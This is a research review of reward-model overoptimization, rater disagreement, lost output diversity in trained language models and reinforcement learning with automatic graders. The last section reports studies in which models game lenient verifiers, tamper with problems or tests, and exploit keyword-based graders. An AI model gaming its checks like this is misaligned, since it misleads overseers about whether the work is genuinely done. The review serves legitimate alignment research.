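Here α determines how quickly the gold reward climbs, and β determines how strongly further optimization erodes the gain. (This β is unrelated to the coefficient on the KL penalty.) Under best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β), then returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

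A change in β can move the peak a long way. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at an n of about 1,400 and has lost only 7% of its gain by 60,000. If β doubles to 0.4, the peak is half as high and comes at an n of about 12, and nine tenths of that gain is gone by 1,024. An experiment that stopped at 1,024 would show steady improvement in the first case and a collapse in the second.

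Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had results only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted their later results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods. More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. With a larger policy of six billion parameters, the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence as with the smaller one.

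One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. The top answer of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The top answer of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. Gao and colleagues point out that single questions don't follow the smooth average curve. The example also shows the limits of the gold model, which scored the pothole above the sponge.

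Gao and colleagues mention in a footnote that they also tried sampling the labels, so that the higher-scoring answer would not always win, but "observed noisier results". They give no measurements, so it is unclear whether sampled labels made the decline earlier or steeper. For overoptimization, the main experiment refutes the strongest claim about disagreement, because the decline occurred without any disagreement.

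Gao and colleagues blamed the decline mainly on responses unlike those the proxy had learned from. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested this explanation more directly. Their gold model had eight billion parameters and labeled 30,000 pairs of responses to train proxies of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Most of the reinforcement learning methods they tried overoptimized the proxy. They then paired each response written during training with one from the starting model and checked whether the proxy and the gold model preferred the same one. The two models agreed 76% of the time when every word or word fragment in the new response was plausible given the proxy's training data, but only 58% of the time when at least one was not. Responses with such implausible words or fragments became more common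 as training went on.

The same rise and fall appears when there is no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used Direct Preference Optimization and two related methods to train models on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 was the final judge. Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting points, and the win rate of the smallest model, with one billion parameters, began to fall almost immediately. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but a curve of the best-of-n form fitted about equally well. The preference labels came from people, and there was no comparison with cleaner labels, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of disagreement.

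### Adding flips to the same experiment

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* repeats Gao and colleagues' design with open models. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that the AlpacaFarm team had trained on human labels. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters and were usually trained on 46,000 comparisons. The experimenters flipped 0%, 25% or 35% of the labels and drew up to 12,500 answers per prompt.

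Some proxies overoptimized under best-of-n even with no flipped labels. Five proxies of 44 million parameters learned from the same clean labels and differed only in their random seed, which set the scoring layer's starting weights and the order of the data. The proxy with the highest error on held-out comparisons did not overoptimize, but some with lower error did. Chance differences in training can matter as much as small differences in accuracy, so a single run with clean labels is weak evidence for or against overoptimization.

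The experimenters nevertheless found overoptimization hard to observe with the number of answers they could draw. When they reproduced Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curves, they used labels with 25% flipped to make the decline visible. They treated noise as a way to make an existing effect observable with fewer answers, so their result is not independent evidence that the effect requires noise.

Khalaf and colleagues made a fuller comparison with the same gold model and the same pool of answers. They trained proxies of 44 million parameters on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 and 80,000 comparisons, with and without 25% of the labels flipped, using four random seeds for each combination. With clean labels, the true reward rose and then fell in some of the runs with 10,000 and 20,000 comparisons. This pattern was more pronounced with flipped labels and with less data.

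Not every run followed this pattern. In some, the true reward fell from the start. In some of the noisy runs, it fell or stayed level before rising at large n, which Khalaf and colleagues call "reward grokking". They suggest that when a proxy has learned from a large dataset, its errors may surface early, so the true reward declines at once and never peaks. If so, the absence of a peak does not always mean that the proxy is good. Comparing the true reward at each n would be safer than counting the runs that look like hacking.

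Khalaf and colleagues also produced the decline without simulating any labels. They took 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and made the proxy score equal to the true reward for most of them. Among the highest-scoring summaries, they reversed the relation, so better summaries got lower proxy scores. Best-of-n again improved the true reward and then reduced it. An error confined to the top of the scale can have this effect because the selected summaries eventually all come from there.

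These results support the more modest claim that noise makes overoptimization stronger or easier to see, but they do not show that noise has any effect that a shortage of data would not. For close pairs, 80,000 labels with 25% flipped carry about as much information as 20,000 clean labels, and Khalaf and colleagues' design includes both datasets. If flips only remove information, the two datasets should produce similar curves. The paper describes the effects of noise and of the amount of data separately and does not make this comparison.

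### Combining several reward models

The main purpose of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* was to test a remedy. An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same response. The experimenters trained five on identical labels with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways:

- The mean score is the average of the five.
- The worst-case score is the lowest of the five.
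- The uncertainty-weighted score is the average minus λ times the variance among the five, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

Suppose four members give response A a score of 2 and the fifth gives it 7, while all five give response B 2.5. Averaging selects A, whose mean is 3 against 2.5 for B. The worst-case rule selects B because A's lowest score is 2. The uncertainty-weighted rule also selects B, because the variance of A's scores is 4, which reduces A's score to 1 when λ = 0.5. The last two rules guard against a large error by one member, which can be enough to make a response win under averaging.

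With clean labels, all three methods prevented overoptimization under best-of-n and raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average for a single reward model. With 25% of labels flipped, the improvement was up to 75%, but using the mean score now led to overoptimization, which the other two methods still prevented. The benefits also held with 35% of labels flipped.

The difference between 30% and 75% probably exaggerates how much more useful ensembles are with noisy labels. Flips lower a single model's gold reward, so the same improvement is a larger percentage of it. By another measure in the same paper, noise made little difference. Answers selected with the uncertainty-weighted score had a higher gold score than a single model's on 57.2% of prompts with clean labels and 58.2% with flips.

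Disagreement among ensemble members is different from disagreement among raters. The members all learn from the same labels, and they differ where those labels leave the right score uncertain. Flipped labels increase that uncertainty, and during reinforcement learning the variance among members started much higher with noisy labels than with clean ones. But if all the labels favor long answers, all five members will probably favor them too, and their agreement will not protect against that bias.

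This limitation may explain why ensembles did less well elsewhere. Dai and colleagues tested the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scores with four reward models, and most of their comparison methods, including the ensembles, still overoptimized. They argue that several reward models can all overrate the same unfamiliar response. In the earlier ensemble experiments, reinforcement learning was also harder to control than best-of-n. The two conservative scores reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) to prevent it. With 25% of labels flipped, a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold reward.

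### Noise that depends on how close the answers are

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* replaces uniform flips with labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, which makes mistakes more common on pairs with close scores. A gold model with 70 billion parameters scored 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. Sampling changed 33.6% of the labels. Two simulated raters who labeled pairs this way would agree between 55 and 66% of the time, which overlaps the lower part of the historical range for human raters.

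The experiment was also well controlled, since for each proxy size tested with noise, the clean and noisy runs shared the same initial model, the same comparisons in the same order and the same test answers. The experimenters varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. They then fitted the curve a + b√(log M), whose form comes from their theorem.

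| Proxy size | Fit with clean labels (R²) | Fit with noisy labels (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.989 | 0.963 |

An R² of 1 would mean the curve passed through every point. Label noise made the fit slightly worse, and the experimenters suggest that more comparisons are needed before random errors average out. For the smaller proxy with noisy labels, a curve based on log M without the square root fitted slightly better (R² = 0.954), so that experiment does not establish the curve's exact form.

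The good fits provide little information about overoptimization. The constants a and b can differ between clean and noisy labels, so both sets of results could follow the curve closely even if noise had halved the gain. Each point is the peak of a best-of-n curve, so the fits leave out any decline beyond it. A developer without access to the gold reward would not know where to stop. The experiment does support the claim that additional comparisons keep helping in roughly the same way when a third of the labels are wrong.

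### Why AlpacaFarm's single judge showed no decline

AlpacaFarm found no overoptimization with one GPT-4 judge, but overoptimization did occur with several gold models whose labels were equally consistent. The experiments differed in several respects.

| Experiment | Judge | Proxy parameters | Comparisons | Largest n | Decline without added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | GPT-4 | 7 billion | 10,000 | 1,024 | Not seen |
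| Gao and colleagues | 6 billion | 3 million to 3 billion | Up to 90,000 | 60,000 | Yes |
| *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* | 7 billion | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 46,000 in most runs | 12,500 | In some runs |
| Khalaf and colleagues | 7 billion | 44 million | 10,000 to 80,000 | 12,600 | In some runs |
| Dai and colleagues | 8 billion | 774 million to 2.7 billion | 30,000 | Reinforcement learning only | With most methods |

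None of these experimenters changed the differences one at a time while keeping GPT-4 as the judge, so any explanation is an inference. The amount of data is an unlikely explanation, because AlpacaFarm's reward models were trained on only 10,000 comparisons, and in the other experiments less data made overoptimization worse.

The proxy's own size fits the results better than its size relative to the judge, which also seems to predict the opposite of what happened. GPT-4 is far larger than a reward model with seven billion parameters, so the proxy could miss more of the judge's preferences than in the other experiments. But AlpacaFarm's reward models had more than twice as many parameters as the largest proxy that Gao and colleagues tested, and about 160 times as many as the ones Khalaf and colleagues used. Since β shrank as proxies grew, the judge's scores would probably peak later with a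 proxy of seven billion parameters.

AlpacaFarm could then have missed the peak because it sampled at most 1,024 answers. That limit corresponds to a d of about 2.4, just below the peak at 2.5 in the example with α = 1 and β = 0.2. Its reinforcement learning runs may also have stopped before the peak, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs much more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize it.

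A small decline could also have gone undetected, because AlpacaFarm's win rates have a standard error of nearly two percentage points. If the win rate had risen by ten points during optimization and then lost 7% of that gain, it would have dropped by only 0.7 points. Gold scores averaged over many answers can reveal smaller changes.

GPT-4's preferences may also have given the proxy fewer opportunities to go wrong. For example, if GPT-4 still preferred longer answers well beyond the lengths in the training data, a proxy that had learned "longer is better" would still agree with GPT-4.

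Whichever of these explanations is correct, the effect of flips in AlpacaFarm fits easily with the other experiments. Noisy labels make a less accurate proxy, which probably has a larger β, a smaller α, or both. Either change moves the peak to a smaller n, and at 25% flips the peak may have fallen within the range AlpacaFarm covered. If so, a consistent judge delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. Extending the GPT-4 runs to 60,000 answers could test this idea, as could training much smaller proxies on the same GPT-4 labels. If neither experiment produced a decline, the explanation would have to be GPT-4's preferences.

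### One set of preferences in every simulation

All the simulations with a gold reward model assume a single true preference and add random errors through flips or Bradley-Terry sampling. The experiments therefore test the effect of slips and near ties, but they can't show whether lasting differences in taste between raters would make overoptimization start earlier. Dai and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap when they list the greater variability of human preferences as a limitation of their set-up.

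Lasting differences between raters would also complicate the definition of overoptimization, which relies on a single gold reward falling. Suppose seven of ten simulated raters like long answers and three like short ones, and the policy's answers grow steadily longer. The gold reward for the three would fall almost from the start, while the reward for the seven might keep rising for much longer. An average over all ten could rise throughout and hide the minority's decline. To separate the effects of different tastes and random error, an experimenter would need one population with fixed, differing tastes and another with a shared preference and randomly flipped labels, matched so that each pair of answers gets the same split of labels in both.

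## Experiments on loss of diversity

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed one family of open models through each stage of training and found that most of the loss of diversity came before the models learned from any preference label. Rater disagreement can't have caused that part of the loss. Its effect on the rest is harder to judge, because the simulations in the previous section measured gold reward and not the variety of a model's answers.

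### What researchers count as diversity

Suppose a thousand people ask a chatbot how to sleep better. Diversity within a prompt is how much those thousand answers differ from one another. Diversity across prompts is how much the answers to different questions differ, and it is low if the model answers every request with the same kind of list under headings. A comparison across models shows whether a user could get something different by switching to another company's chatbot. To judge how much variety there should be, researchers also need a sample of what people themselves would write or choose.

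The simplest measure of diversity is a count of distinct words and phrases, but it can miss a loss of ideas. Most researchers therefore also use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. Texts with nearly the same meaning have a cosine similarity close to 1. Karouzos and colleagues compared stories by a base model, which had learned only to continue text, and a fully trained version. The score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

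If a question has a known set of valid answers, coverage is another option. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, divide the effective number of valid answers that a model gives by the number that exist. A model that could name a thousand cities but names only ten, equally often, scores 0.01. (GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when they asked it for a random city.)

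For comparisons with people, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

C = sum over answers of (probability of the answer)²

The collision ratio is the model's C divided by the human C, where C is the chance that two choices match. If people choose between a long and a short answer 60 to 40, two people's choices match 52% of the time. If a model gives the long answer 98% of the time, two of its answers match 96% of the time, for a ratio of 1.85. A ratio below 1 would mean the model is more varied than people.

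### Early comparisons before and after feedback

One of the early comparisons was *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) by Robert Kirk and colleagues, a different group from the one behind PRISM. According to Skobelev and colleagues, it found that RLHF reduced diversity in summaries, both within and across prompts, on several measures of wording and meaning, but found no meaningful difference on general instructions.

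*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. Each generated 200 continuations of "Grace Hopper was". The chat model's continuations fell into distinct clusters, while the base model's were more scattered. When Mohammadi steered the chat model away from its usual answers partway through a continuation, it returned to one of them. The chat model was trained on example conversations as well as human feedback, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

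### A taste that raters share

Even raters who agree with each other could narrow a model's answers if they shared a preference for familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call this preference typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025). According to Skobelev and colleagues, the paper's evidence is that raters tend to favor responses to which base models assign higher probability, even when the responses are matched on correctness. The matching rules out the explanation that base models assign higher probability to true statements and raters reward truth. But raters might still be rewarding clear writing, if base models also happen to assign higher probability to it.

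The formula for the best policy under the KL penalty shows what such a taste would do. Suppose the reward is a response's quality plus w times the log of its probability under the starting model, where w is the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward gives

trained probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + w/β) × exp(quality / β)

If the starting model tells one of two equally good jokes three times as often as the other, training without typicality bias (w = 0) leaves the ratio at three to one. With w = 0.1 and β = 0.1, raters prefer the more common joke only 53% of the time, but the trained model tells it nine times as often as the other. With w = 0.5 and the same β, raters prefer it 63% of the time, and the ratio grows to 729 to one.

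The reward model in this example has learned the raters' preferences perfectly. As with sycophancy, hiring more raters would not remove the bias, and a deterministic judge with the same taste would also make the policy's outputs less varied. Typicality bias is therefore an alternative to disagreement as an explanation for lost variety. It is also consistent with training amplifying small majorities, because it explains why the majority so often favors what the model was already likely to write.

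Zhang, Yu and colleagues' remedy is a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example that asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then draws one joke according to those probabilities. Asking for a list may account for most of the benefit. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports tests with up to 100 answers per question, in which the original Verbalized Sampling prompt reached 78% coverage with GPT-4o, while a plain request for many answers reached 93%. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 89% and 92%. These results are evidence about the remedy more than the diagnosis, since a prompt could restore variety regardless of what had suppressed it.

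### Similar answers within and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence that models repeat themselves and one another. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as for a metaphor or a company motto. For 100 of these requests, they drew 50 responses from each of more than 70 models, and they reported detailed results for 25 of the models.

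When a model answered the same request several times, its responses had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request. Average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a page about wealth and self-help. Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p sampling, which discards words much less probable than the most likely one and so allows a higher temperature, but 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

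A score of 0.8 is less extreme than it looks. Jiang and colleagues give a reference range of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses, but note that this only indicates the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer baseline by pairing original responses that addressed the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after the correction.

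The paper's main illustration also needs correcting. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 metaphors about time and saw two groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues took responses from 43 of the original models and had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90% and weaving in 3%, and many rarer comparisons made up the rest. The responses were therefore highly concentrated, but around one idea instead of two.

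Neither team measured how often people would choose a river. The comparison is ancient, so a model that favors it might be copying human habits faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but did not use it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Rewording the request also changed the measurements. Across 15 newer models and 12 topics, asking for a metaphor from a poet who avoids clichés nearly tripled the number of independent directions in which the pooled embeddings varied, from 44 to 120. Among responses that a model could classify, the share that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Some of the measured variety probably came from new wording for the same ideas.

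### Items on which 25 people disagreed

Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human judgments per item. People rated 750 responses from 1 to 5 and compared 500 pairs, for 31,250 judgments in total. Raters were almost evenly split on many pairs.

The researchers then compared the average human ratings with scores from six reward models, four language-model judges, and 56 language models, using the probability each of the 56 assigned to a response as its score. The scores correlated less with human ratings when responses were similar in quality and when they divided the raters. Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models give different scores to responses that people like equally, so training favors one of them without good reason. At the usual values of β, even a small mistaken difference in score could make one response far more common than the other.

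The lower correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Choosing responses with similar average ratings leaves less variation for any judge to predict, which by itself lowers correlations. The average ratings of contested responses are also noisy. If 25 ratings are spread evenly over the scale, their average is 3, with a standard error of about 0.28. Many of the differences between such averages would be due to chance, so even an ideal judge could not predict them. Comparing these averages with those from a second group of 25 raters on the same items would show how much correlation was possible.

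### Which stage of training narrows the answers

Karouzos and colleagues could compare the training stages because the developers of Olmo 3 released the model at each one. Two versions with seven billion parameters went through supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), Direct Preference Optimization and reinforcement learning. The Think version reasons at length before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, removed the reasoning and measured how much the final answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

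| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The supervised data probably explains much of the contrast. Think imitated 2.3 million examples from only two teacher models, while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's supervised training began from the narrowed Think model and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity.

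The order of the stages makes it harder to tell how much diversity each one removes. Preference optimization had a small effect on Think, but Think had little diversity left to lose by then, so this does not show that it is harmless. In Instruct, preference optimization removed 23% of the base model's diversity. GPT models had judged some of the preference pairs, and the researchers did not vary how consistent those labels were. Models that skipped both stages and trained directly against automatic graders kept 93% of their diversity on average.

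Some of the loss was an improvement, because a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 83% of the drop remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming problems. Creative writing has no correct answer to check. On that task, both versions lost 63% of the base model's diversity, while a model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

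In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of supervised data more directly. They built training sets of about 200,000 short stories each, spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics, and fine-tuned models of 2.5 billion parameters on them. Models trained on more topics wrote stories on a wider variety of topics. The experiment involved no raters, so the narrowing came only from imitating the training stories.

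In a separate comparison of public models, Springer and colleagues found that larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-trained models generally wrote less varied ones. They suggest that larger models fit their fine-tuning data more closely and so reproduce more of the data's narrowness. A simulation that uses small models might therefore underestimate how much diversity large models lose.

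Their remedy adds short descriptive tags, such as a topic or a location, to the text a model first learns from. Fine-tuning then teaches the model how to answer given the tags, but leaves how it chooses tags mostly unchanged. When someone asks for a story, the model picks tags and then writes to fit them. On a measure of variety in characters, places and other story elements, the 2.5-billion-parameter base model scored 8.56. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 6.88, while the tagged method reached 8.30.

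Fine-tuning can also restore variety if the examples come from the population that the model should resemble. Skobelev and colleagues gave four small models questions from three large opinion surveys, along with a description of a demographic group. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning they repeated themselves more than people in the group agreed with one another. The fourth model's ratio was close to 1. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 human answers, all four models' ratios stayed within 10% of 1 on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer answers could make the ratio worse. For the model that started near 1, it rose as high as 2.2 on one survey before recovering.

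The model's opinions also moved closer to people's, which matching the amount of human variety would not guarantee. The median total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move for the model's answers to match people's, fell from between 32% and 76% to between 6% and 11%. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence of the human distribution from the model's. A divergence of 0.01 therefore allows a gap of at most 0.1. This result applies to imitation of human answers. Skobelev and colleagues note that preference training can have an optimum that is itself narrow, which more data would not change.

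On programming problems, two of the same four models were more varied than people before fine-tuning, and the median ratios for all four ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. However, the human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python, so some of the extra variety may have come from mistakes. Fine-tuning on people's programs moved all four ratios towards 1.

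Given these results, the model that enters preference training is a better baseline for simulations of feedback training than the base model. If an experimenter compares the final policy with the base model, variety lost in supervised fine-tuning will look like an effect of the raters. The experimenter also needs to measure the baseline model's variety before preference training begins.

### Changing the objective with the same labels

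According to the theory of pooled preferences, the KL penalty causes much of the narrowing. Slocum and colleagues tested this by weighting entropy separately. They trained Mistral-7B, an open model, on Anthropic's preference data with either ordinary Direct Preference Optimization or their version of it. The model trained the ordinary way kept reusing the same name and family relationship in its two-sentence stories about a doctor.

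Raising the temperature is the usual way to get more variety from a finished model, but it flattens the probabilities for each word separately, and a single bad word can ruin the rest of an answer. At a temperature of 1.4, one of the doctor stories turned into fragments of computer code. The entropy weight instead flattens the distribution over whole answers, and in theory it keeps the best answer the most probable.

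Slocum and colleagues compared the two approaches on 500 prompts with 16 responses each, pairing each of three measures of diversity with each of three measures of quality. Their method gave a better trade-off than temperature in all nine pairings, and in six of them it beat every sampling method they tried. Quality still fell when they weighted entropy heavily, though the answers did not become mostly nonsense.

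Extra variety also helped with hard problems. Given 128 attempts at the hardest questions in a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the more varied model outperformed ordinary training by 10% and ordinary training with a higher temperature by 4%. It needed only 84 attempts to match ordinary training with 128. On easy and medium questions, ordinary training did best, since a model that usually answers correctly gains little from trying something else.

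Raters disagreed on 37% of the pairs in Anthropic's data, and that disagreement was the same for both methods. The choice of objective still changed how varied the model's outputs were, so conflicting labels did not guarantee variety. Slocum and colleagues suggest that label noise may be one reason quality fell at high entropy weights.

### Changing the raters

None of these language-model experiments varied how much raters disagreed. Springer and colleagues varied the spread of the fine-tuning data, Skobelev and colleagues varied the amount of human data, and Slocum and colleagues varied the objective. Jiang, Karouzos, Mohammadi and their colleagues observed the diversity of existing models. Robert Kirk and colleagues compared models before and after training on feedback.

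*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) uses a toy problem in which each "response" is a single number. One simulated rater supplied 40% of the labels and preferred numbers very close to −2.5. The other supplied 60% and preferred numbers around 2.5, but accepted a wider range. A model trained as if one rater had given all the labels failed to capture either rater's preferred range.

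A likely reason is that the two raters have opposite preferences everywhere between −2.5 and 2.5. Labels on any two well-separated numbers in that range split about 60 to 40, so the middle scores nearly as well as the peaks even though neither rater likes it. Here disagreement spreads the model's probability too widely instead of collapsing it. With a small β, the same split could still push the policy to one end.

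A direct test with a language model would train three copies of the same supervised checkpoint on the same pairs. One copy would learn from majority labels, another from the label of one randomly chosen rater per pair, and the third from majority labels with enough random flips to match the second copy's rate of disagreement. The 500 pairs from *Artificial Hivemind* are probably too few for this, but the much larger Community Alignment dataset also has many raters for some of its prompts.

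Theory predicts that at the same β, the copy with majority labels would lose the most variety. Comparing the copies at equal KL divergence from the checkpoint would remove much of the difference caused by stronger optimization. Any remaining difference between the second and third copies would come from the raters' actual preferences, since the two copies' labels would conflict equally often.

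## Training with automatic graders, where no rater can disagree

A word counter, a set of unit tests and a program that checks answers against an answer key always give the same output the same verdict. Developers use such programs instead of a reward model for much of their training on mathematics and code, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a prompt, the grader gives each one a 1 or a 0, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If reward hacking and mode collapse occurred only when raters disagree, RLVR should produce neither.

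A consistent grader can still be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers. The configurations accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference but written differently. Unit tests more often make the opposite error and accept programs that don't work.

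### Models that learned to satisfy the grader

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) give the cleanest demonstration in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains, says which ones go east, and asks for a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". A lenient checker tested only whether the output labelled each train in the puzzle correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains also passed. A strict checker renamed the trains and cars first, so a real rule still passed but a list failed.

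The two runs differed only in the checker that supplied the reward. In the lenient run, scores from both checkers rose together until about step 250. The lenient score then kept rising while the strict score leveled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the strict run, the gap stayed near zero. If the strict score counts as the gold reward, the lenient run shows overoptimization against a grader that never varied. Gao and colleagues had already found overoptimization with deterministic gold reward models. Helff and colleagues ran each condition once, on one kind of puzzle.

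In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) used a similar design with three models, three tasks and three random seeds. For each task, they wrote one reward that matched the instructions and another that favored something else, and trained a separate copy of the model on each.

| Task | What the wrong reward favored | Hacking rate, wrong reward | Hacking rate, right reward |
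|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0% |
| Score two responses that people liked equally | Preferring the one from a particular company's model | 93–100% | 0% |
| Write a program that passes every test | Passing some tests and failing others | 59–67% | 11–15% |

These rates are high partly because the wrong rewards directly contradicted the instructions. On the first task, a model could not earn reward honestly. The experiment shows that training moves a model toward what a consistent grader rewards, even when that departs from the stated goal, but it provides little evidence about how often models find a flaw in a grader that mostly works.

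*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation. The models had to edit a small program to combine given numbers into a target value, but they could also earn the reward by tampering with the problem or its tests. Other researchers had already documented this kind of tampering in the training of production models. With reinforcement learning alone, two of the eight models learned to cheat, while the rest got better at arithmetic.

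Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the models that had not cheated on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model. They had kept every solution that passed the tests, so 1.2% of the examples were cheats. After this fine-tuning, two more models reached cheating rates of 80 to 90% during reinforcement learning, though Llama-3.1-8B still almost never cheated. The grader was as consistent and as easy to fool as before, but those two models now produced the outputs that fooled it more readily.

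Some grader flaws do little damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or an expanded set (about a hundred per task). The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the two groups of models ended only 0.2 points apart on new tasks, and Zhang's statistical bound rules out a gap above about 0.75.

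About half of the wrongly rewarded programs in the main experiment had real bugs, and the rest were mostly disputable cases. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training, and the untrained models already wrote the same faulty programs. Zhang concludes that training selected mistakes the models already made and did not teach them to look for gaps in the tests. The runs lasted 400 steps with models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the results could differ with longer training or larger models.

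### Errors that recur and errors that average out

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random grading errors with consistent ones. They trained two models to add and subtract long decimals and changed only the grader. The table shows how often each trained model got new problems right on a single attempt.

| Grader's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
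| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two keywords had different effects because they led the models to answer differently. Models rewarded for "Certainly" started with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly, while models rewarded for "python" wrote code they could not run and made up its result. Few outputs contained "python" at first, so the grader's initial error rate did not predict the collapse.

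Averages explain why random errors did less harm. Suppose a grader accepts wrong answers with probability f and rejects right ones with probability g. A right answer earns 1 − g on average and a wrong one earns f, so being right is worth

1 − f − g

If a grader rejects right answers and accepts wrong ones with the same probability e, right answers get 1 − 2e more reward on average than wrong ones. Randomly flipping preference labels with probability e shrinks the margin by which they favor one output over another by the same factor, 1 − 2e. A grader that accepts every right answer and half of all wrong ones still gives right answers 0.5 more reward on average. But if a grader accepts every output containing a certain word, right answers get no extra reward once the model always uses that word.

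The harmful rule did less damage when it was applied inconsistently. When the "python" rule applied only 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the rule and learned almost as fast as with an accurate grader. At that rate, a wrong answer containing the word earned an average reward of 0.5, compared with 1 for a right answer. A grader that always gave such answers half credit might have had the same effect, so the benefit may come from the smaller average reward rather than the inconsistency.

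Random errors can still do serious damage, however. Gupta and Joshi summarize an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B lost only about four points when rewards were reversed on 40% of questions, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the usual tolerance for noise may be partly specific to Qwen models.

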